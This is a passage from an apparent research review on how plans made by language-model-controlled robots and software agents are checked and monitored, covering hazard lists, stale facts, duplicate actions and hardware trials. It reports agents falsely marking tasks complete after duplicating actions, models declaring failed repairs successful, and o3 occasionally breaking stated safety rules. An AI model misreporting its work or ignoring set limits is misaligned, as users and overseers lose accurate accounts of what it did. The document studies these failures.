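Testing parts of the prompt separately shows how much the list of hazards matters. When GPT-5.4 only had to track the state, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at 1.13. When it only had to check for hazards, latent failures fell to 0.55, but immediate failures were still 1.57. Self-Refine also reduced latent failures, to 0.40, with a review checklist that mentions raw meat, unwashed vegetables and hot appliances. More careful checking revealed contamination only when the list included it. The full prompt, which combined hazard checks with state tracking, did better than the hazard checks alone.

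Foresight did much less for the smaller models, which ran with their thinking mode off:

| Model | Plans without failures, plain | With foresight | Latent failures per plan, plain | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1.73 | 1.32 |
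| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 1.09 | 0.92 |

Llama 3.3 70B still made more than four immediate failures per plan with foresight. Naming a hazard helps only if the model can infer when it occurs, and a small model may make mistakes about what the robot is holding long before the plan reaches a step where bacteria matter.

SIMMER's own audit is incomplete as well. According to its published outline, the program looks for contaminated, uncooked and unwashed food and for appliances left on, but it doesn't compare the dish with the recipe. A cake without baking powder, which Lu and colleagues give as an example of a latent failure, would apparently pass. So even the 54% is only the share of plans with no failure that the program can detect.

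### Misread instructions

A checker can also approve a plan for the wrong task. GAVEL, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses two small language models to turn an instruction into a list of objects with their relations and a list of goals. The rollout then tests the plan against these lists. If the instruction is to deliver the sweet potato but the models list the ordinary potato instead, a plan that delivers the ordinary potato will pass.

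In the test with 500 combined instructions, 38 failures remained after checking and repair. Errors in extracting the objects caused 21 of them. Nine came from plans that did not meet their goals, and five from plans that could not run. Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding the instruction is now the bottleneck.

A stronger planner may compensate for some of these errors, because it reads the original instruction as well as the lists. At the same rate, object extraction alone should cause about four failures in 100 instructions, but GAVEL failed on fewer than one in 100 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and the same two small models. This is only weak evidence, because the smaller test set may have contained few difficult instructions.

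Translation errors can also leave the robot without any plan. LLM+P failed on all 100 SIMMER tasks before it produced one.

### Shapes and movements

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a symbolic plan can establish that a robot should pick something up before putting it down, but not how it should do either. How the robot picks up an object affects how it can put it down. Suppose a robot is moving a potato from a fridge to a microwave and grips it from above. At the microwave, its hand hits the top of the opening, so it can't put the potato in with that grip. It should have gripped the potato from the side at the fridge. Both steps still pass a rollout, because the gripper is free at the fridge and the microwave is open.

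Task and motion planning deals with this by searching for the order of actions and the movements together. If a movement turns out to be impossible, the planner can go back and change an earlier grip. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) showed the benefit clearly in simulated tabletop experiments, where methods that did not plan for geometry often completed many intermediate goals but very rarely the whole task.

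A motion planner can also give the language model better feedback. The system in *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) controls two robot arms. Its symbolic planner cannot detect when the arms would collide or an object is out of reach. When the motion planner fails, the system reports which action and which arm caused the problem and what collided.

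Plans can still fail when the check includes geometry. In *Lang2Manip* (2025), a language model proposes the steps and a motion planner tests the movements. The system completed 17 of 20 trials, and most of the failures came from out-of-reach grips or positions that the language model had miscalculated.

### Actions that nobody proposed

Suppose the potato robot never proposes closing the fridge. A system that checks each proposed action can't catch this omission, because there is no action to check. Such omissions were the most common error in the AppWorld tests by Oh and colleagues.

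The checker BlackSwan left 35% fewer required changes undone than ACCORD. Its advantage was similar for other errors, with 39% fewer changes with wrong values and 26% fewer unwanted changes. BlackSwan probably catches omissions because it also checks the action that ends the task, and can reject that action if a required change is missing.

A check at the end needs a standard for what counts as complete. BlackSwan uses the instruction, and GAVEL uses the goals and safety rules. Both systems are likely to miss a needed step that appears in none of these, such as wiping chicken juice off the fridge handle.

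### Extending the model while planning

One remedy is a richer environment model, but building one takes a lot of work. Lu and colleagues had a language model write most of the first draft for SIMMER and still had to review all the actions and objects by hand. The result covers cooking, so a robot that also does the laundry would need another set of rules, such as rules about bleach.

The system by Xiao and colleagues, HUME, adds only what the current task needs. It compares the goal with the model and lists the objects and properties that are missing. A language model then proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, each with the condition under which the robot can test it:

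| Missing | Hypothesis | What the robot needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | There may be a plate in the fridge | To stand at the open fridge |
| Property | The plate is orange | To hold the plate |
| Rule | Pressing this button turns on the kitchen light | To be in the kitchen |

Each hypothesis starts as unknown. A classical planner includes the tests in its plan and gives any action involving an object with an untested hypothesis ten times the usual penalty, so it tends to schedule the tests first. It plans as if every test will succeed, and if one fails, the language model proposes something else.

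In a demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of the "+" button would add ten seconds. The display showed that the first press had added five, so the robot corrected the rule and set the right time. In another task, it had to turn off the living room light. It pressed the wrong switch, went to the living room to look, and then tried the other one. Pressing a button to learn what it does was harmless in these tests but would be unsafe with some machines.

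HUME can identify a concept missing from its environment model only if the instruction points to it. If the user asks for a chicken burger, HUME can infer that the robot has to check the filling. Nobody asks for "a potato without salmonella", so HUME would not add contamination to its model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the missing concepts must appear in the task, and suggest learning those that don't from failures.

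The tests can also give wrong answers. In one failure, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger. The robot's grip can cause such mistakes even when it has the right tool for the test, because its fingers may cover the label or turn a remote control's red button away from the camera.

### Learning rules from failures

A robot can also learn missing rules from its own mistakes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, describe an agent that does this in the following way:

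1. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and the agent compares the predictions with what happens.
2. The language model writes rules that explain the results, revises older rules and turns them into code.
3. A program runs the rules on the recorded actions and discards any rule that makes a wrong prediction.
4. The program selects a small set of rules that corrects as many of the language model's mistakes as possible.

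If the language model predicted that a robot holding a potato could open the microwave, and the door stayed shut, the robot might learn a rule that it cannot open a door while holding something. The next time, that rule would override the model's prediction, and the robot would receive an explanation and a suggestion before acting.

Most of the evidence comes from the game Minecraft, where an agent had to make tools and other objects. It succeeded in 37% of the tasks without a world model, 38% when a language model predicted the results of its actions, and 69% with learned rules added to those predictions. A language model's general knowledge was of little use as a check until the agent had adapted it to the game. Giving the agent the rules without any predictions raised success to 61%, so most of the improvement came from the rules.

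The predictions reduced token use overall because the agent had to replan less often. It used about 60,000 tokens per task with them and 72,000 with the rules alone. On the easiest tasks, though, the predictions increased token use from about 16,000 to 23,000.

This method would not discover the cutting board problem. Zhou and colleagues compare only whether each action succeeds, because this is more reliable than comparing detailed state descriptions. Slicing vegetables on a dirty board succeeds, as the language model predicted, so the robot has no mistake to learn from. Learning from failures fills gaps that cause immediate failures but leaves most of those whose effects appear later. To learn about the board, the robot would need a later signal, such as a sick guest, and would have to trace it back to the right step.

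An agent can infer the wrong rule even from an immediate failure. *RPMS* (2026) includes a rule that an agent stored after trying to take a potato from a countertop in ALFWorld. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent concluded that it must be at the location and that the container must be open. The first condition is sensible, but the second doesn't apply to a countertop, which has no door. A robot that applied this rule literally might refuse to take anything from a counter.

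The system in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) guards against such rules by testing each one on past actions and keeping it only if it never rejects an action that worked. In ALFWorld, most of the surviving rules concern whether the agent has a free hand and whether the agent is in the right place. These rules are useful, but designers usually write them themselves.

Wu and colleagues also propose checking that a new safety rule doesn't contradict the existing ones before the system adds it. For example, if a tall glass tips over, a language model might suggest a rule to move all top-heavy objects slowly. They have not built this part yet.

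Learned rules can also get in the way. In an example from *Sentry* (2026), an agent shopping in a simulated online store had three rules from earlier failures in its prompt throughout the task, and it kept comparing products after it had found a suitable one. For a robot, the biggest problem is likely to be the failures themselves, because it may have to break a glass to learn that glass is fragile, while a Minecraft agent that falls into lava can start again.

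### Refusing or asking a person

If the robot has no way to test an assumption, it can refuse the task or ask a person, who can smell the potato in a second. But models often do neither. Yeke and colleagues gave vision-language models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, because they were ambiguous, impossible or beyond its abilities. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model for planning robot actions, did so in 16.5%.

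Better prompts raised the robotics model's score to 93.6%. However, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, because the test contained no instructions it should have followed. The result therefore doesn't show how many reasonable requests the new prompts would make the robotics model refuse.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing software agents on pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. Models that were better at solving tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

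In IS-Bench, which covers 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but lowered the share of tasks they finished, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

Asking a person takes their time, so a robot needs a rule for when to do it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to work out which next actions are still plausible. The robot acts if there is only one and asks for help if there are several. Researchers measure the burden on the user with the help rate, the share of steps at which the robot needs a person. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to lower this rate while keeping the chosen probability of success.

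Asking the user only when more than one action is plausible works well if the robot has to choose between two tables or two potatoes. It works less well when the environment model lacks a property or rule. If the user says "heat the potato", running the microwave may be the only plausible action, so the robot would not ask whether somebody should pierce the potato first. To catch this, the robot would have to ask whenever it could not test an important assumption, even if it had no doubt about what to do next.

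The agent also has to ask its question early enough. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found agents that cancelled a flight, discovered they could not book the replacement, and only then reported the problem. A robot should likewise ask about the potato's smell before heating it, while the person can still choose another potato.

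## What a check misses when its information is out of date

A plan can fail even when the robot checked the right fact correctly, because the fact may change before the robot acts. Suppose the potato robot looks into the microwave, finds it empty and drives to the fridge for the potato. While it is away, somebody puts a plate of leftovers in the microwave. The environment model's entry for the microwave's contents was correct when the robot made it.

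Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, but the condition changes before the program acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the term to language model agents, where the condition can change between one tool call and the next. They examined 66 tasks for agents with banking, messaging, travel and office tools. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, and a change in between could have made the later call wrong.

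Some of the gap between checking and acting is the model's thinking time. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use a web browser, points out that the page can keep changing while the model works out its next click. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.70 seconds between two dependent calls. Combining the calls into one tool, which ran both without going back to the model, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. A robot can do something similar by looking into the microwave with the potato already in its gripper, then putting the potato in immediately. But most of a robot's gap comes from driving and handling things, so faster thinking alone will not close it.

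### Where stale facts come from

Facts go stale for several reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Other people or machines change the scene | Somebody eats the potato | Looking again just before acting |
| The robot's own earlier steps change it | The robot puts the potato on the counter, then looks for it in the fridge | Updating the record after every action |
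| The map is old | Somebody has rearranged the kitchen since the robot mapped it | Treating stored positions as hints |
| A tool reports a change too early, or the change does not last | The gripper reports a grasp, but the potato slips out on the way | Checking the result, and checking it again before relying on it |

The robot's own actions should be the easiest cause of outdated information to handle, since the robot can keep track of them. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a robot fetches a blue ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. If it plans the next task with its original map, it looks for the ball under the table. Rebuilding the map from scratch does not fully solve this, because something may now hide the ball, or the new map may not identify it as the same ball. The system in the paper therefore moves the ball within the existing map, compares this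 predicted map with new camera images, and saves the corrected version.

Changes made by other people are harder to handle, and some planning systems leave them out. In the problem Wang and colleagues define for GAVEL, some objects are in unknown places, but only the robot's actions change the scene. Yang and colleagues' system, EPoG, updates its graph and replans after new observations. They assume that a robot entering a room sees everything except what is inside closed containers. EPoG could therefore detect that a potato is missing from the counter, but not from a closed fridge.

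### How quickly a record goes wrong

A simple model shows how much the age of a fact matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement. If people move an object every T minutes on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, the chance that an observation is still right after t minutes is:

P(still right) = e^(−t/T)

For an object that people move every two hours on average, a ten-minute-old observation is still right with probability e^(−1/12), or about 92%. But a plan usually depends on many facts. If it depends on ten such facts, and they change independently, the probability that all ten are right is only about 43%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the robot would need observations less than 37 seconds old.

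Most kitchens contain a mixture of things that move often and things that hardly move. Suppose four of the ten facts change every two hours on average and the other six every two days, and the robot can recheck any of them ten seconds before it acts:

| Facts rechecked just before acting | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The six slow ones | 72% |
| The four fast ones | 97% |
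| All ten | 99% |

Rechecking the four fast-changing facts is nearly as effective as rechecking all ten. A fact's age alone is a poor guide to its reliability, because a slow-changing fact is more reliable after an hour (98%) than a fast-changing one is after ten minutes (92%). A robot therefore needs to estimate how often each kind of fact changes, which it could learn from its own records of where it found the mugs and whether the doors were open.

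In real homes, changes are not independent. Somebody who clears the table moves several things at once, so the chance that all ten facts are right is higher than the model predicts. Changes also cluster around meals, when people are most likely to want the robot to heat a potato.

The calculation also assumes that a new look always gives the right answer. If the camera check is only 90% accurate, overwriting a fact that is 92% likely to be right makes the record slightly less reliable. It is better to combine the new reading with the record. For a yes-or-no fact, if the two agree, the chance that they are right rises to about 99%. If they disagree, the old entry has about a 56% chance of being right, and the robot should look again.

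### Planning with an old map

*LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) tested how much it helps to update a scene graph while the robot works. The system starts with a map of rooms, furniture and movable objects, but marks every movable object as unseen. A language model then chooses one action at a time. A simulator checks the action against the graph and makes simple repairs, much as GAVEL does. To confirm where something is, the language model chooses the "discover objects" action for a piece of furniture. A vision-language model then describes the camera image, and its description replaces the old entries for that place.

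The LookPlanGraph paper tested 50 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 in OmniGibson. In half of the tasks, the starting map deliberately had wrong object positions. The table compares LookPlanGraph with two other systems. SayPlan Lite, the paper's simplified version of SayPlan, writes a whole plan from a map that does not change. ReAct could use the same camera tool as LookPlanGraph. In the last two rows, the camera tool returned the true objects and relations instead of the vision-language model's description.

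| Method | VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 | OmniGibson, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayPlan Lite | 39% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
| ReAct | 30% | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| LookPlanGraph | 60% | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| ReAct, perfect perception | 50% | 34% | 63% | 66% |
| LookPlanGraph, perfect perception | 92% | 86% | 74% | 71% |

Because the map was wrong for half of the tasks, a planner that relied on it could hardly succeed at more than 50% of them. With GPT-4o in VirtualHome, SayPlan Lite came close to that limit, and LookPlanGraph scored only four percentage points higher, or two tasks. In OmniGibson, LookPlanGraph led by two points.

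LookPlanGraph's success rate rose by 29 to 39 points when it was given perfect perception, so misread images held it back more than poor planning did. GPT-4o described everything correctly in only 44% of the VirtualHome images and 59% of the OmniGibson images. In crowded images it often missed repeated objects, for example listing three apples when there were eight. When the robot looked again, it therefore replaced some outdated information with new errors.

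Even with perfect perception, ReAct failed in half or more of the VirtualHome tasks. Onishchenko and colleagues found that it relied too much on its earlier actions and repeated similar searches, such as opening one drawer after another. LookPlanGraph puts the current scene and remembered positions into the prompt at every step, which helps the model choose where to search next.

Remembered positions can be useful even if the robot treats them only as hints. On a set of office tasks, LookPlanGraph solved 62% with these hints and 51% without them. The hints in that test were correct, though, so a map with many errors would help less.

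When the map is correct, checking it against the surroundings takes extra effort for little gain. On 177 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks with a correct map, LookPlanGraph solved 60% and SayPlan Lite 61%, but LookPlanGraph used almost three times as many tokens per action, not counting those for updating the graph. A robot with estimates of how quickly its facts go out of date could save some of this effort by confirming only the ones likely to have changed.

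Onishchenko and colleagues also tried the system in a real office with seven rooms and 130 objects, where it completed 12 of 15 tasks. In one task, it had to pack a colleague's backpack, although the map contained none of the items it needed. It found a cup, a notebook and a computer mouse, and left unrelated objects alone. A person carried out the actions and supplied the camera images, so the trial tested planning and perception but not a robot's movements.

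### When the result of an action arrives late

A robot's record can also be wrong about what the robot has just done. Suppose the robot sends a wireless command to microwave a potato for three minutes and gets no reply. The command may have been lost, or the microwave may have started and only the reply was lost. If the microwave did start and the robot sends the command again, the potato may cook for six minutes instead of three.

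Actions like this are not atomic, meaning that the response does not reliably match what happened. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish four cases:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the action may have taken effect, but no reply arrives.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action has taken effect, but a check still returns the old state.
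- **Partial success:** only some of the effects occur.
- **Stale conflict:** somebody else has changed the state since the agent last looked, so the action fails.

One proposed remedy is a layer of software between the agent and its tools. When a tool's response is unclear, the software waits briefly and checks whether the intended result already exists. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the software repeats the action only if it returns false. The check has to cover the complete result, because checking only that an invoice exists, for example, would miss a wrong amount.

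Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each setting. In the hardest setting, 35% of calls timed out after being sent and 25% of changes became visible late.

| Task, hardest setting | Duplicates without checking | Duplicates with checking | Success without checking | Success with checking |
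|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The agent that didn't check had instructions to repeat failed calls without looking, so the comparison exaggerates the gain over a careful agent. In a separate test, an agent that checked and never repeated anything succeeded in about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%. One that checked and then repeated actions that appeared to be missing succeeded in about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. The difference is small for such a short test, but it suggests some of the repeats did harm. The check can return old information and lead the agent to repeat an action that has already worked.

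Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem on a much larger scale, with 25,930 runs of nine language models on simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. When the first request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent a second request.

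Checking can't fully prevent duplicate commands unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Li proves this by comparing two worlds, which can be adapted to a kitchen. The command to start the microwave is lost in the first kitchen and delayed in the second. Until the delayed command arrives, the robot sees a microwave that is off in both kitchens. To heat the potato in the first kitchen, it has to send the command again at some point. If the delayed command still hasn't arrived by that point in the second kitchen, the robot sends the command again there too, and both commands arrive.

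Waiting helps if the longest delay is short and known. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of the tasks right without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, that figure was only 84% even with an hour's wait, and a task took 50 minutes on average. It is better to give each intended action a key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats the request, so the receiver can ignore the repeat. When every service accepted keys, the agents almost always used them, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

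Some commands don't need a key, because repeating them changes nothing. "Close the door" is safe to send twice, but a second "add ten seconds" would add another ten seconds. A designer can therefore make many repeated commands harmless by having them name the final state, such as "set the timer to 40 seconds".

Li also found that a check with outdated results can be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated 31% of actions when the check lagged, but only 13% when they had no check. With no check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened. After a duplicate, the agents reported the task as complete in 90% of runs, so a user who relied on the report would rarely notice.

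### Keeping a list of what the plan still needs

Even a perfect check before the first action cannot cover what changes later, so the robot also has to monitor its surroundings while it works. Execution monitoring means keeping a list of the facts that the rest of the plan depends on, and planning again when an observation contradicts one of them. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early example, PLANEX. This program carried out plans from STRIPS, an early classical planner, on a wheeled robot with a camera and a bar for pushing boxes.

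PLANEX works out the list backwards from the goal. Fikes calls the facts that must hold before action i a kernel:

Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − add(aᵢ))

Here pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that action i needs, and add(aᵢ) is the set it makes true. The kernel before an action thus contains everything that this action or a later one needs, except what the rest of the plan will supply itself. For a short plan to bring a cold potato to the table, the kernels are:

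| Facts the rest of the plan needs | Next action |
|---|---|
| Gripper free, potato in the fridge | Go to the fridge |
| Robot near the fridge, gripper free, potato in the fridge | Open the fridge |
| Robot near the fridge, fridge open, gripper free, potato in the fridge | Take the potato |
| Robot holding the potato | Go to the table |
| Robot holding the potato and near the table | Put the potato down |
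| Potato on the table | None; the task is complete |

After every action, PLANEX works up this list from the bottom until it finds a row in which every fact holds, then carries out the action in that row. If somebody hands the robot the potato at the start, the robot skips the fridge and drives to the table. If the fridge door swings shut before the robot has taken the potato, the robot opens it again. If the potato falls on the floor on the way to the table, no row holds, and the robot needs a new plan.

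Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, store these facts in a triangle table. It has a row for each action and a column for each earlier action that supplied a fact, plus one column for facts true at the start. For instance, "robot holding the potato" goes into the column for taking the potato and the row for putting it down. Each kernel is a rectangle in the table. The rectangles overlap, so PLANEX can test a shared fact once and, if it is false, rule out every kernel that contains it. This mattered because each test required a logical proof, which took considerable computing time.

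Fikes gives an example in which the robot has to push three boxes together using a map that has three errors. The first box is already beside the second, an unknown box is in the way, and a door that the map shows as open is closed. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it, adds it to the map and drives around it. It then reaches the place where the first box should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the map. Since the first two boxes are already together, it skips the step that pushes them together. At the closed door, no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors. The robot then returns to the last step of the original plan.

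PLANEX compares its kernels with the robot's map, not with the room itself. The map was out of date about the closed door from the beginning, but PLANEX could not detect this until the robot had driven there. A monitor therefore works best when the robot also makes fresh checks of facts that change quickly. These checks cannot replace the monitor, because a robot that checks only the next action's preconditions, as in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, can miss a change that affects later actions.

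Active Epistemic Control contains a modern version of the monitor. After approving a plan, the system replans if an action fails unexpectedly or a new observation contradicts a grounded fact that the remaining plan needs. The approval guarantee applies only to the moment when the system commits to the plan, and monitoring does not extend it. Qu does not describe skipping steps that have become unnecessary, which PLANEX could do.

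Monitoring can lead to constant replanning if every small error triggers a new plan. *GraphThink* (2026) describes a planner that replaces outdated relations in its scene graph as the robot works, but replans only after selected events. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) found no surveyed work that connected map updates to monitoring whether a plan is still valid. It also found no current system that uses a failed grasp to decide which part of the map to look at again. Fikes had planned for something similar in 1971, when his robot missed the box and photographed the place where the box should have been.

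### Actions that monitoring cannot undo

Monitoring, like any check after the action, cannot prevent the first mistake. If the robot puts a glass bowl down where the table used to be, the monitor detects the error only after the bowl has broken. PLANEX's method of retrying a failed step also assumes that the failed attempt did no damage.

For such actions, the robot has to keep the gap between check and action as short as possible. With the two-hour average above, the chance that a fact has changed is 8% after ten minutes and about 0.14% after ten seconds. If a wrong action causes a loss of 100, as in the example of the metal bowl in the microwave, the average loss falls from 8 to 0.14. A small risk always remains, and the robot may also misread what it sees.

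Sometimes the robot can keep a fact from changing after checking it. Programmers do this with locks, which stop other programs from altering a file between the check and its use. The robot can't keep a whole kitchen from changing, but it could stay in front of the microwave after looking inside, or hold the edge of the table while it puts the bowl down.

Whether the robot can interrupt the action also matters. It can stop pouring water when somebody moves the glass, or switch off the microwave when it sees sparks, so monitoring during these actions limits the damage. Once it has let go of the bowl or cut into a pepper, it is too late to interrupt. Li's scoring reflects this difference by counting a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund has still temporarily paid twice.

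## Results on robots and other physical equipment

At the end of 2026, general language models can control robots, but not reliably. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test with ten household and industrial tasks, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. The same model averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks on real two-armed robots in tests by the robotics company XDOF, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

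Every model walked the simulated humanoid to the goal in every navigation episode, but in 90 episodes the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

Progress is fast. In XDOF's tests, which repeat each task 30 times, GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6% two months earlier. Across the five robot benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system had a success rate of 80% or more on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Most of the hardware studies below used older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, so current models would probably plan better.

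Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. The main systems below likewise leave the movements to other software.

### A robot with its checks in the prompt

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, gave OpenAI's o3 control of Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera near its gripper. The robot worked among three tables with tools, a box and a bottle of bleach. o3 both planned and executed the tasks, using four tools:

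- **Snapshot** returns what the robot currently knows as short facts, such as which object is on which table.
- **Event check** returns anything that has happened since the last check, such as an emergency stop.
- **Reflect** records the model's plan and reasoning.
- **Act** carries out exactly one action, such as driving, looking, picking or placing.

Each action has a contract that describes its parameters and its main preconditions and effects. After each action, the tool returns either success or a reason for failure, such as an unreachable position. Lima and colleagues consider this report essential because without it the model may generate a plausible but wrong reason for a failure.

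The prompt requires o3 to take a snapshot before starting, refresh it after actions and check for events. The robot must also retract its arm before driving and look for free space before placing anything. The robot's software plans the arm movements, but only the prompt requires o3 to look at a table first. Another model, o4-mini, reads the log to judge whether the robot has made a real attempt or only talked about the task.

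After about a day of adaptation, the same system also controlled Valdemar, a farm robot, but only in simulation. The table shows what the checks caught and missed in five of the seven experiments.

| Task | What checking caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the multimeter in the box and take it to table 2 | No specific catch reported | In some runs, the robot put the box down without checking for free space |
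| Pick up a tool for driving screws | After an emergency stop, the robot noticed that its arm was disabled and waited | The planned grasp would have hit the table, so a person stopped the robot |
| Take a box with a multimeter in it to table 2 | The robot looked at table 2 before fetching the box | No problem reported |
| Take everything to table 2 | The robot returned to table 1 to see whether anything was left | It put the box down using an old view of table 2 |
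| Scan three places in a garden (simulation) | The robot interrupted its round to recharge | It could notice a low battery only between actions |

In the third task, the robot has to check table 2 before it picks up the box, because it cannot point its camera at the table while holding a full box without tipping out the contents. It looks at table 2, drives to table 3 for the box and returns. This avoids placing the box on an unseen surface, but somebody could put a cup on table 2 while the robot is away.

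Lima and colleagues describe these runs without counting them, so the study has no success rates, and it has no comparison with a robot that doesn't check. It does show that instructions in a prompt are a weak form of checking, since o3 checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in a row, and occasionally broke safety rules that the prompt stated more than once. A program that refused every "place" action until the robot had a recent view of the table would have stopped the blind placements.

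The fixed list of actions worked as a hard limit. When a user told Valdemar to fly to Paris, the model declined, and it had no action for flying in any case. It also declined to do a somersault, but offered driving patterns that were impossible too.

### Tools for looking and inspecting

*Words to World*, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, includes a stricter check. Before each operation in its biology laboratory, the software checks conditions such as the liquid volumes, the state of the pipette tip and whether the agent's last observation is recent enough.

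The robot arms, cameras and laboratory instruments are simulated, and the medical task uses recorded patient data, although the title suggests real equipment. The benchmark therefore tests how models use the controls of physical devices, not how well those devices work.

Its 77 tools and game actions fall into six groups:

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 14 | Take a photo from a chosen angle |
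| Action | 28 | Move both robot arms |
| State inspection | 10 | View a device's current settings |
| Context and resources | 7 | Read the manual for a LEGO part |
| Planning | 8 | Check a camera plan for collisions |
| Assessment and submission | 10 | Submit the final photo |

Dai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They also tested Qwen 3.8 Max on four of the tasks. They connected the models to the tools through different harnesses, the software that runs an agent's loop. The table gives results for OpenAI's models with Codex and for Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. Some scores are pass rates and others give partial credit, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

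| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a document | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Scan an object in 3D | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 40.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| Answer questions on a long document | 64.4 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| Diagnose a patient from measurements | 53.3 | 44.8 | 63.3 |
| Control a smart home | 95.2 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Film a product | 60.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
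| Build a given LEGO structure | 10.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Run a biology experiment | 76.5 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Design a LEGO structure for a purpose | 40.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Play tabletop games | 45.0 | 45.0 | 46.3 |

The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra built 50% of the LEGO structures with Codex but only 10% with another harness, Pi. With Pi, Qwen 3.8 Max recognised 80% of the hidden objects but completed no LEGO tasks of either kind.

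The agents did not adjust the number of observations they made to the difficulty of the task. In the recognition task, they looked at a heavily hidden object about as many times as at a clearly visible one, so they stopped too early in hard cases and looked more than they needed to in easy ones.

Extra observations also didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The LEGO task allows a position error of at most 3 millimetres, and the models missed deviations of this size even with several camera views. They sometimes misjudged much larger ones. In one run, two bricks drifted about 21 millimetres, but GPT-6 dismissed this as minor settling and reused the old coordinates. In another, Claude Opus 5 declared a repair successful and planned to place a brick at the old location, although the supporting bricks had moved about 70 millimetres.

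Agents had a similar problem with timing in the smart home tasks. They often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was not in the required state at the scheduled time. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 10 of the 15 tasks with timing requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 8.

Dai and colleagues did not test the agents without the inspection tools, so the scores don't show how much these tools help. The errors suggest that an agent also needs a reliable way to interpret what it sees, such as a program that compares each brick's measured position with the planned one.

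### Real arms with and without checking

Few hardware experiments compare the same robot with and without a check. Two from autumn 2026 include a combined 180 trials, counting only trials of the full system and of the version with no check.

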